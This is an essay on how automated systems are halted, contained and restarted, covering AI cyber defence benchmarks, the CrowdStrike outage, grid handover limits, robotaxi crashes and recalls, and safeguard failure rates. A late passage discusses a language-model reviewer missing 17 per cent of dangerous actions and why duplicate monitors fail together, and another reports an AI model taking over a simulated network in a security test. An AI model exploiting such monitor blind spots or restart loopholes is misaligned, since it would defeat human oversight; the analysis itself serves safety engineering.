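Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) lists five tests proposed by David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): reversibility, reach, impact, criticality and predictability. The list is useful because an action can pass one test and fail the rest. Staff can undo a new firewall rule as quickly as they can reconnect a laptop, but the rule may affect everybody in the company, and it is hard to predict what it will break. An easily reversible action can also have permanent effects.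 A hospital can reconnect a heart monitor, but staff may already have missed an alarm while it was disconnected.

Time limits keep a mistaken isolation from lasting indefinitely, but they are risky when nobody is at work. If an isolation starts at 2 a.m. and expires at 6 a.m., and staff arrive at 8 a.m., an intruder has two hours on a reconnected computer.

New detectors also need limits. Microsoft first runs each one in *audit mode*, where it flags suspected attacks but does not contain them, and then releases it gradually. If a detector fires 300 times in audit mode without a mistake, its makers can be about 95 per cent sure that at least 99 per cent of its alerts are correct. A single company might wait years for 300 real attacks of one type, so this testing favours vendors that can pool data from many customers. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* recommends introducing automatic actions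 gradually too, starting with a narrow set and adding more as the software proves reliable.

### Defenders that learn

Most automatic responses follow a playbook, a set of rules that people wrote in advance. Researchers have also trained defenders with reinforcement learning, but these are still experimental. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say that they know of none in production use and that nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulators and small test networks.

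Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more realistic tests, described in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained automated defenders in a simulator and then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines, where simulated employees worked while an automated attacker tried to break in. Similar earlier experiments had used fewer than ten machines. The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each run lasted two hours, about as long as the attacker needed to reach its goals on an undefended network.

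The researchers counted both the damage from the attack and the disruption from the defence. A hand-written policy stopped the attacker but reacted to every alert, so it disrupted a lot of legitimate work. One of the learned defenders also stopped the attacker, and consistently had less damage and disruption combined. Five people with experience of reading security logs did better still, mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms.

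Five people is a small sample, and they had far more time than they would have in an average breakout. Even so, the result suggests that the software, though it can already react quickly, is worse than people at deciding which alerts to ignore.

Rice and colleagues examined the most widely used simulated test, the fourth CAGE Challenge. A defender loses points when simulated users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker does damage, so a score closer to zero is better. The researchers reran the two defenders that others usually compare themselves with, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and obtained almost the published scores. They then changed the attacker's habits:

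| Defender | Published score | Rerun | Standard attacker in the comparison | Changed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −136.43 | −842.76 |

The changed attacker took control of machines faster and returned more often to those it already controlled, but it had no new techniques. While there was still more of the network to explore, half of the standard attacker's actions on a captured machine did damage, compared with 95 per cent of the changed attacker's. Losses grew about sixfold. Some of that increase would have happened with any defender, because the attacker was more destructive. Even so, a company that chose a defender by its published score would have had little idea what a more aggressive attacker could do.

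The scores are also a poor guide to how well a defender makes decisions. About 41 per cent of KEEP's loss came from a one-point penalty for every command to restore a machine from a clean copy, which the challenge's reward tables don't list. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6 per cent of its restorations were correct. A simple hand-written rule got 65.2 per cent right and recovered more machines, yet in one set-up it scored 333 points lower than KEEP, almost entirely because of the penalty. Through luck alone, two identical copies of a defender could differ by 14.9 points, while first and second place on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart.

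If a command arrives while a defender is still carrying out its previous action, the simulator discards the command without reporting an error. Rice and colleagues wrote a supervisor program that could overrule the defenders. When it waited for a defender to finish before sending a command, scores improved by 25 to 28 points against the standard attacker, and by 173 and 316 points against the changed one. The same flaw would matter a great deal in a real network, where a human supervisor might believe that a machine was clean when the order to restore it had never taken effect.

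### When the defence does the damage

An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender's mistake can cause the same disruption as an attack because defensive actions affect systems the company needs. Martin reports Chismon's remark that some board members would see little difference between the two, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". Attackers also know whether they have succeeded, because their program either runs or doesn't. Defenders often can't tell whether an action stopped an attack or interrupted something harmless, which makes it harder to train defensive software.

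Security software with high precision can still shut down a business, because its mistakes tend to come in groups. Suppose a vendor's software makes 10,000 correct containments in a year across all its customers. It also makes 100 mistaken ones, all at one company on the morning it installs a new payroll program, and the company can't pay anyone. The software's precision for the year is still 99 per cent.

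An attacker can cause false alarms on purpose. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. If a company with 2,000 employees allows five attempts, an attacker who knows their usernames can lock everybody out without getting into any account. This takes 10,000 wrong guesses, or less than two minutes at 100 a second. On some kinds of connection, an attacker can also fake an important supplier's address, so that an automatic block cuts off the supplier.

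The company can give attackers less reason to provoke lockouts by blocking the source of the password guesses instead of locking the accounts. But blocking computers one by one achieves little if the guesses come from thousands of hijacked machines. A cap on the number of accounts the software may lock each hour would keep most employees working, and a rapid rise in lockouts towards the cap is a good reason to call someone.

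### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest failure of automated defence so far involved CrowdStrike's Falcon software, with no attacker or false alarm. Falcon runs a sensor on each customer's computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe almost everything but an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new attack techniques.

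At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that contained a faulty rule. According to its later analysis, the rule compared 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the last position, so the sensor had never tried to read the missing value. The new rule required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's software for checking such files before release was also written on the assumption that there were 21 values.

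CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines but including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time because they crashed at each restart before they could receive a correction.

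A staged release would have helped, but a cap on isolated machines would not, because the software did not try to isolate any. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the sensor program, but it sent the rule files to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. If it had sent this file to 1 per cent of customers' computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

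Releasing rules in stages leaves most customers without the newest ones for a while, and an hour's delay is twice the average breakout time. But the delay only matters to customers who are attacked during that hour with a technique the new rules cover. The computers in July 2024 crashed almost immediately, so even a ten-minute delay would have been enough to reveal the fault.

### Is speed the problem?

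Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech and stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the security industry is using the speed of AI to sell the wrong remedy. Fast automated attacks are decades old. In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the then tiny internet in under 24 hours, and WannaCry spread between networks without human help. Breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hutchins says attackers could automate most of the steps inside a network with an ordinary script, but haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough by hand.

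The essay's best argument is that vendors' AI for sorting alerts faster shortens the decision part of the time budget but leaves the action as slow as before. In many companies, the people who sort alerts can't disconnect a computer or cancel a password. They have to call in other departments to discuss what to do, and the whole process can take days. If the remedy takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29, the company loses even if the AI judges the alert instantly.

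Hutchins would rather prevent the attack from working, which doesn't require anyone to react. In the example of the stolen hash, a Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps passwords and hashes in a separate area that the intruder can't read. A company can also give every computer a different administrator password and block connections between computers that don't need to communicate.

Hutchins favours automatic containment when false alarms are rare. Employees almost never extract passwords from a computer's memory by accident, so software should immediately isolate the computer and lock the stolen account. Most security products can already do that without generative AI. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether companies should let language models judge ambiguous alerts, and whether they should spend money on that before fixing their passwords. By contrast, The Wall Street Journal's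 *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) calls for defensive agents that "reason and react faster than any human".

Part of the argument is now out of date. In September Hutchins wrote that attacks automated with AI were still extremely rare. By 3 November, experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws that AI was finding, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says attackers were combining hacking tools designed for security testing with cheap open models. These tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once.

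Hutchins also pointed to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending it. Each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500. That evidence is out of date because, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the institute's hardest test, which contained no planted flaw, by 1 December.

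However, the NCSC largely agrees with Hutchins on the remedy. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also said the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may not be. Chismon had said in September that organisations could not yet rely on AI agents for defence, and suggested they begin with low-risk tasks such as summarising threat reports.

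Better basic security and automatic containment also help each other. If an intruder finds no useful passwords on the first computer, breakout takes longer, and people have time to handle more of the intrusions. Fewer successful attacks also mean fewer alerts, so analysts reach the serious ones sooner. A company that can afford only one improvement should probably choose better passwords and permissions, because these also protect it against the intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds.

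AI can also do some of the preventive work. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. These fixes would change live systems, so they carry the risks that Chismon describes. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC's latest advice is to install security updates within hours. That leaves less time to test each update on a few machines first, which makes another failure like CrowdStrike's more likely.

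### A power grid under attack

Mistakes by automated defences are more serious in a power grid, where the wrong action can cut off a city's electricity, than on a network of laptops. Yazdinejad and colleagues use an imagined attack on an electrical substation to work out which decisions software could make alone. In their example, a defence system watches the network that operators use to monitor and control the substation. It detects apparently malicious commands to the *protection relays*, which disconnect a power line when the current becomes dangerous, and it responds within milliseconds.

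| The system may do this alone | A person must authorise this |
|---|---|
| Cut off part of the control network | Change the rules that the relays follow |
| Send control traffic by another route | Open or close physical switches |
| Block suspicious outside addresses | Alter the safety logic of other industrial controllers |
| Set up decoys to mislead the attacker | Continue past a fixed time limit |

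The division is based on the possible damage. Relays apply their rules locally, so they can keep protecting a line while part of the control network is down. A mistaken change to those rules could leave the line unprotected or black out a district. Network actions also have drawbacks, because operators who lose contact with a substation can no longer see its readings.

The system must also hand over to a person when any one of four conditions holds:

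*t > T*, or *confidence < c*, or *risk > r*, or *effect on others > x*

Here *t* is how long the system has been acting by itself. The operators and regulators set the four limits beforehand. When the system passes a limit, it must either ask for permission or switch to a more limited mode. Suppose the operators set *T* at ten minutes and *c* at 95 per cent. If the system is 97 per cent confident and the other two limits allow it, it can cut off the affected part of the network immediately, but somebody has to renew the decision ten minutes later. If it is only 90 per cent confident, it has to ask first.

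The paper is inconsistent about decoys, listing them both among the actions the system may take alone and among those that should bring in a person. Decoys are hard to classify because a fake control panel harms nobody if only the attacker finds it, but could mislead an engineer during an emergency.

The limit on effects on others is the hardest to apply, because neighbouring countries often share a grid. Suppose cutting off the substation's network also cuts off readings that an operator across the border uses to balance supply and demand. Under the rule, the system must wait for a person or take a more limited action, even though the attack may still be advancing within milliseconds. This is another case of the governance latency gap, and the person who can approve the action may also not represent the country it affects.

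Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that neighbouring operators agree in advance which automatic actions are acceptable, and that each system notify the neighbours when it takes one. The notification arrives too late to prevent the disruption, but it can help avoid a misunderstanding. International rules on cyberattacks depend heavily on what a state intended, and nobody intended anything at the moment the software acted. An operator who has agreed to lose a neighbour's readings for up to ten minutes can prepare to run the grid without them. Without such an agreement, the operator would see a foreign connection fail during an attack and might reasonably conclude that the neighbour was responsible.

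## What the system does after it stops

When defence software cuts off a substation's control network, only part of the system stops, and the relays have to keep working. A factory saw may lose power immediately, while a robotaxi may first have to drive to the kerb. Designers choose in advance what the system does when a stop is triggered, and the right choice for one emergency can injure somebody in another.

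### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

| Category | What the controls do | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the motors at once | A small drill that stops almost by itself |
| 1 | Brake with the motors, then cut the power | A heavy grinding wheel |
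| 2 | Brake with the motors and leave the power on | A robot arm holding an engine |

Suppose a grinding wheel coasts for 60 seconds after losing power, but its motor can brake it in three seconds. If the wheel catches a worker's sleeve, a category 1 stop, which brakes the wheel before cutting the power, is far better. But the motor can brake only while its electronics work, and they may have failed. A timer helps by cutting the power after four seconds, whether or not the wheel has stopped.

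An arm that lost power while holding an engine might drop it. A category 2 stop avoids this by keeping the motors powered, which also lets the arm resume quickly, but a fault in the controls could move the arm while somebody is standing next to it. The standard therefore doesn't allow category 2 for emergency stops. For ordinary stops, a separate monitor can check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves.

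### Software that stops halfway

Stopping a program can leave its work half done. To move $100 between two bank accounts, a program subtracts the money from one and then adds it to the other. If a forced stop comes between the two steps, $100 disappears. Databases prevent this by treating both steps as a single *transaction*. The database logs each change and makes the changes final only when the whole transaction is complete. If the program stops early, the database performs a *rollback*, using the log to undo the first step.

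An AI agent's task usually consists of many transactions. For example, an agent might be converting an online shop's prices from dollars to cents, so that 40 becomes 4,000, when a safeguard halts it after 6,000 of 10,000 products. Each change was a complete transaction, so the database has nothing to roll back, and customers now see 6,000 products at a hundred times the right price. Staff could restore last night's backup, but that would also erase every order since then. If the company has kept the old value of each price the agent changed, staff can undo those changes without losing the orders.

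Some effects are outside the database. If the agent has already emailed customers about the new prices, the company can only send a correction. Programmers call this a *compensating action*, and it may come too late for anyone who has acted on the first email.

Finishing the job is sometimes easier than undoing it, especially if the agent has already changed 9,900 prices. But finishing means restarting a program that a safeguard has just halted. A better design prepares all the new prices in a separate copy and switches the shop over in one step at the end. A halt before the switch leaves the shop's prices unchanged.

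### Machines that have to keep going

An airliner over an ocean can't simply stop if a flight computer fails. The runway may be three hours away, and the equipment that flies the aircraft has to work until the aircraft lands. Engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it keeps doing its job after a fault, and *fail-safe* if a fault makes it shut down harmlessly.

A car in the fast lane of a motorway also has to keep going after a fault, though for much less time. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), it could brake at 4 m/s² and stop in 7.5 seconds, but it would then be standing in front of traffic moving at that speed. To stop on the hard shoulder instead, it might need 10 seconds to find gaps, 15 seconds for three lane changes and 7.5 seconds to brake. Its steering, brakes, sensors and at least one computer therefore have to work for about 33 seconds after the fault.

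If a backup computer fails on average once every 1,000 hours of use, the chance that it fails during those 33 seconds is about nine in a million. Over three hours the chance is 0.3 per cent, so an airliner needs better backups or more of them. Both figures assume that the backup was working when the first fault occurred and that the same fault did not disable it too, which could easily happen if the two computers shared a battery.

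The fallback state for automated vehicles is the *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, the industry's standard classification of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. The standard explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

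A car on the hard shoulder and a car stopped in the middle of a junction could therefore both count as having reached the minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes four years of trying to get a minimum standard added to the definition. He argues that a car that waits for remote help in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The classification matters for robotaxis because they have no driver to take over.

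### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman while it was driving to its fallback state. Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed it with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman combined the timelines from both investigations.

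The woman was crossing against the signal when traffic from the other direction blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.8 seconds before | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
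| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.2 seconds after | Its front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stopped |
| 1.83 seconds after | It began to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected while it was still moving |
| 8.8 seconds after | It stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car sent the command to brake about half a second after she entered its lane. If it had braked immediately, it would not have hit her. The worst failure came after the first stop, when the car pulled over because its collision detector had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a glancing blow to the side because it clears the lane, but with a person under the car, it was the most dangerous thing the car could have done.

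A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car might have driven up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated this as a problem with the car's own movement and stopped. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it in place while they freed her.

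The first stop resembled what is called a category 2 stop in factory machines. The car was at rest with its motors still powered, and nothing prevented it from moving again. Koopman argues that the car had enough evidence of a probable injury that it should have needed permission from the remote staff to move. The staff connected about three seconds after the first stop, so a ten-second wait would have blocked one lane but given them a chance to see what had happened.

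The remote staff might still have made the wrong decision. One remote operator saw the woman flung onto the bonnet, yet Cruise initially classed the crash as minor because the staff had described it that way. But a wrong decision would have been no worse than what the car did by itself.

Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to pull over because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. No direct evidence supports this, but it would explain why Cruise treated a stationary car as the more urgent problem.

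Less than three hours after the crash, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop at first, but only for a twentieth of a second, and the staff did not yet know that it had then dragged the pedestrian.

### Many cars stopping at once

If 1,000 robotaxis each stop in traffic for ten minutes a day, at random times, about seven are stopped at any moment, too few to matter much in a large city. But if they depend on the same remote staff or the same server, one failure can stop all 1,000 at once.

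On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that their plan is safe. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

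Waymo does not give the number of requests or the capacity of its staff, but invented figures show how quickly such a backlog grows. If 90 requests arrive every minute and the staff can answer 30, then after 20 minutes the queue is:

*(90 − 30) × 20 = 1,200 requests*

Even if no more arrive, clearing it takes:

*1,200 / 30 = 40 minutes*

A car that sends a request at the end of the 20 minutes therefore waits 40 minutes for an answer that takes a worker perhaps 30 seconds. If ten new requests are still arriving each minute, the staff need an hour to catch up. At 30 seconds an answer, 15 people can handle 30 requests a minute, but handling 90 would take 45 people. A company is unlikely to keep 30 extra people on duty every evening in case of a power cut. The example assumes a very large fleet, since a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests.

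The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. If 300 of the waiting cars are blocking junctions, staff can free them all in ten minutes by answering them first. If staff answer in order of arrival, some of those cars would wait the full 40 minutes. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so answering a few of them first might have freed many more. Choosing which cars to answer first requires software that treats the fleet as one system, and Smith has seen poor management of such queues across the industry.

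Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had also considered that the staff might have answered but the cars rejected every suggestion as unsafe. Remote workers at such companies often advise a car instead of driving it, so a car that rejects all their advice stays where it is.

Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively", which presumably means asking remote staff less often. In the invented example, the queue would never form if the cars could answer two thirds of their questions themselves. But asking less often also removes a check that Waymo introduced out of caution. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars need that check less now, although Waymo doesn't report how often the remote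 staff corrected a car's plan.

A fleet that loses contact with its remote staff can't get help. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites media reports that at least 100 cars stopped. Nobody was hurt, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of them.

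One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when the car stopped abruptly. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Customer service did not answer, and the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours.

The police said they suspected a system failure, but no one has established anything more about the cause. An automated message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central system than that so many had faults in their driving software at once. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

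Zhu also said that cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside. If the link was the problem, they would have had to do so without help, so cars need to be able to find a safe place using only their onboard systems. China later suspended new permits for robotaxis, which limits how many more cars can stop together but does not change what existing cars do when their link fails.

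### Blocking the road or moving too soon

A stopped robotaxi does the most harm when it blocks an ambulance. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. It had recorded several cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare, and noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

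Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo, which then had driverless cars in 11 American cities, as the letter's obvious target. Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026) reports that emergency officials had told regulators that the performance of driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding", with cars freezing on active roads. NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

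Moving out of the way after a stop can be a mistake. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they were obstructing it, and drove past while children might have been crossing. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed that December. The cars hit nobody but received 12 citations in about seven weeks. The corrected software prioritises staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

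In November 2026 Waymo issued another recall, this time because its cars might not stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This suggests that the car treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see who had given it. The system in the Tempe crash lost earlier information in a similar way.

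A safer rule would keep the car stopped until it sees a clear signal to go, such as the bus folding in its stop arm or the officer waving the car on. Losing sight of the officer would not count. But the officer may leave without waving, and a car that waited indefinitely would become another obstruction for the fire engines. The car could ask remote staff for help after 30 seconds, but in a citywide emergency its request would join the same queue as all the others.

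### Who may restart it

Safety standards for factory machines separate the reset from the restart. After an emergency stop, a worker has to reset the safeguard deliberately. The reset only allows the machine to run, and starting it takes a second command. If the safeguard surrounds a dangerous area, the reset button should be out of reach from inside that area, in a place where the worker can see all of it. Otherwise somebody might restart a robot arm while a colleague is still repairing it.

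An automatic reset is reasonable when the danger was outside the machine and the sensors can detect that it has gone, such as when a person has walked past a robot arm. A market can reopen after a fixed pause. If a fault in the primary system caused the stop, waiting does not help, because the fault will still be there when the system restarts.

Repeated restarts can also cancel a limit on losses. If a monitor halts the agent that wrongly issues $50 refunds after ten of them, the loss is $500. But if another program restarts the agent every ten minutes with a fresh allowance of ten refunds, the 48 restarts in an eight-hour night cost another $24,000. A cap of three restarts would limit the extra loss to $1,500. Lengthening the wait after each failed attempt also helps, because a temporary fault may clear in that time and staff have longer to notice a permanent one.

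Whoever restarts the agent has to check both why it stopped and what it left unfinished. If the agent stopped after sending a refund but before recording it, it will send the same refund again. Giving each refund a unique reference number lets the payment service recognise and refuse the duplicate.

When one car in a fleet has a fault, someone also has to decide whether to stop the rest. Cruise's chief executive called the San Francisco crash an extremely rare event and kept the other cars running. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then needed the regulator's agreement to restart in the state.

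An outside authority can judge whether a restart is safe only if it knows what went wrong. The department accused Cruise of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials the day after the crash, but that connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in those meetings, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead the officials, but it did not interview them. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November.

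Waymo's freeway service shows how a fault can come back after a restart. In July 2026, Waymo said that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. By October the cars were back on freeways, and between 1 October and 6 November they had eight incidents in closed lanes. Three more followed on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

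California then banned the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew them from freeways in the rest of the country. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it is still developing the permanent remedy. The cars can keep working on ordinary streets in the meantime, so this stop disrupts service much less than suspending the whole fleet would.

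Tests before a restart may miss the conditions that caused the problem. Waymo validated its school-bus correction before installing it, yet Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said the correction was in place. Some of those later violations may have had other causes. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how long regulators should watch the next freeway correction. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the correction changed nothing and incidents occurred independently, the chance of seeing none in two weeks of normal service would be:

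*e^(−(8/37) × 14) ≈ 5%*

Two weeks without an incident would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen, though not that it had fallen to zero. The three on 9 November suggest that incidents come in clusters, perhaps around particular roadworks, so a longer period would be wiser. If Waymo sent back only a tenth of its cars, collecting the same evidence would take about 20 weeks, but a failed correction would be much less likely to put three cars into construction zones in one day.

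## How a stop can itself fail, and how it is tested

Regulators can judge Waymo's freeway correction within weeks because the cars depend on it every day, but everyday operation doesn't show whether a rarely needed safeguard works. An emergency stop button with a broken wire looks the same as a working one until someone presses it. At Knight Capital, the fault that kept Power Peg from stopping went unnoticed for seven years.

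### Faults that nobody notices

If a robot arm's scanner loses power, its signal disappears, and the controller can respond by stopping the arm. But if the scanner's lens fogs over, the scanner keeps reporting an empty room. This kind of fault, which engineers call a *dangerous undetected failure*, stays hidden until somebody tests the scanner or walks up to the arm.

For safeguards that have to act less than about once a year, engineers calculate the average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the safeguard doesn't work when someone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it from the rate of undetected faults, *λ* per hour, and the time between tests, *T* hours. Suppose that faults occur at random and that every test finds them. The chance that the safeguard has failed *t* hours after a test is then about *λt*. It rises from zero just after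 one test to *λT* just before the next, so the average is:

*λT / 2*

If a stop develops faults at a rate of 0.00001 an hour, or one in about 11 years, and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average chance that it will not work when needed is 4.4 per cent. Testing it every month instead would lower that chance to 0.37 per cent.

Regular tests can find faults across a plant, even though most tests find nothing and can seem a waste of time. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component with two undetected faults per million hours. With yearly tests, about 56 years would pass on average before a test found a fault in one such component, but a plant with 25 of them should expect to find a fault about every second year.

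A second stop that works separately from the first, called a second *channel*, helps a great deal. Suppose either channel can stop the machine, so the safeguard fails only if both have failed. The chance of that at time *t* is about *(λt)²*, which averages out at:

*(λT)² / 3*

In the example, the chance that both channels are broken at once is about 0.3 per cent. This is higher than 4.4 per cent squared (about 0.19 per cent) because both channels are tested at the same time each year, and each is most likely to be broken just before its test. If staff tested one channel every January and the other every July, the chance would fall to 0.16 per cent.

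### Shared causes

These calculations assume that the two channels fail independently, but a single event can disable both. Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that a fraction *β* of all faults affects every channel at once. The functional-safety company exida gives the formula for two channels, which becomes:

*((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2*

If a tenth of faults affect both channels, the chance that the stop fails rises from about 0.3 per cent to 0.65 per cent, and shared faults account for two thirds of that total.

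| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 4.4% |
| Two independent channels, tested yearly | 0.3% |
| Two channels, a tenth of faults shared | 0.65% |
| Three channels, a tenth of faults shared | 0.45% |
| Two channels, a twentieth of faults shared | 0.45% |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.37% |

Halving the shared faults reduces the chance that the stop fails as much as adding a third channel does. If a tenth of faults are shared, adding channels cannot bring that chance below 0.44 per cent. Frequent testing helps more than either change, at least when tests take few resources and find every fault.

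Real equipment seems to share more faults than engineers used to assume. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values of *β* between 11 and 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an earlier handbook. The largest increase was for fire dampers, from 5 to 20 per cent. In the two-channel example, that change would raise the chance of failure from 0.45 to about 1 per cent. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no shared failures while others had many, which suggests that local design and maintenance matter a lot.

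An AI system and its safeguard can fail from the same cause. If the driving software and the emergency brake use the same camera, low sun can blind both. A monitor trained on the same data as the primary system may misjudge the same unusual scenes. If a stop command travels over the network that a fleet of cars depends on, one network failure can strand the cars and prevent anyone from reaching them. A power cut can disable a safeguard along with everything else, but designers can avoid this by using brakes that need electricity to stay open and therefore engage when the power fails. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the live database, so one command deleted both.

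Shared training matters particularly when one language model checks another. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of the dangerous actions in its test. If a second reviewer missed the same share independently, only about 3 per cent would get past both. But a second copy of the same model with the same instructions would miss mostly the same actions, so the figure could stay close to 17 per cent. The taxiing aircraft's monitors are a better example, since satellite positioning and measurements of acceleration are unlikely to fail together.

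A safeguard also gives no protection while it is out of service. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a two-channel system with one undetected fault per million hours in each channel and repairs that take a month. If staff switch off both channels to repair one and keep the machine running, the repairs add about 0.15 percentage points to the chance of failure, almost 60 times as much as the undetected faults. Leaving the healthy channel on removes nearly all of the risk added by repairs, and stopping the machine during repairs removes the rest. A company that turns off an agent's monitor for maintenance should therefore stop the agent too.

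### What a clean test record proves

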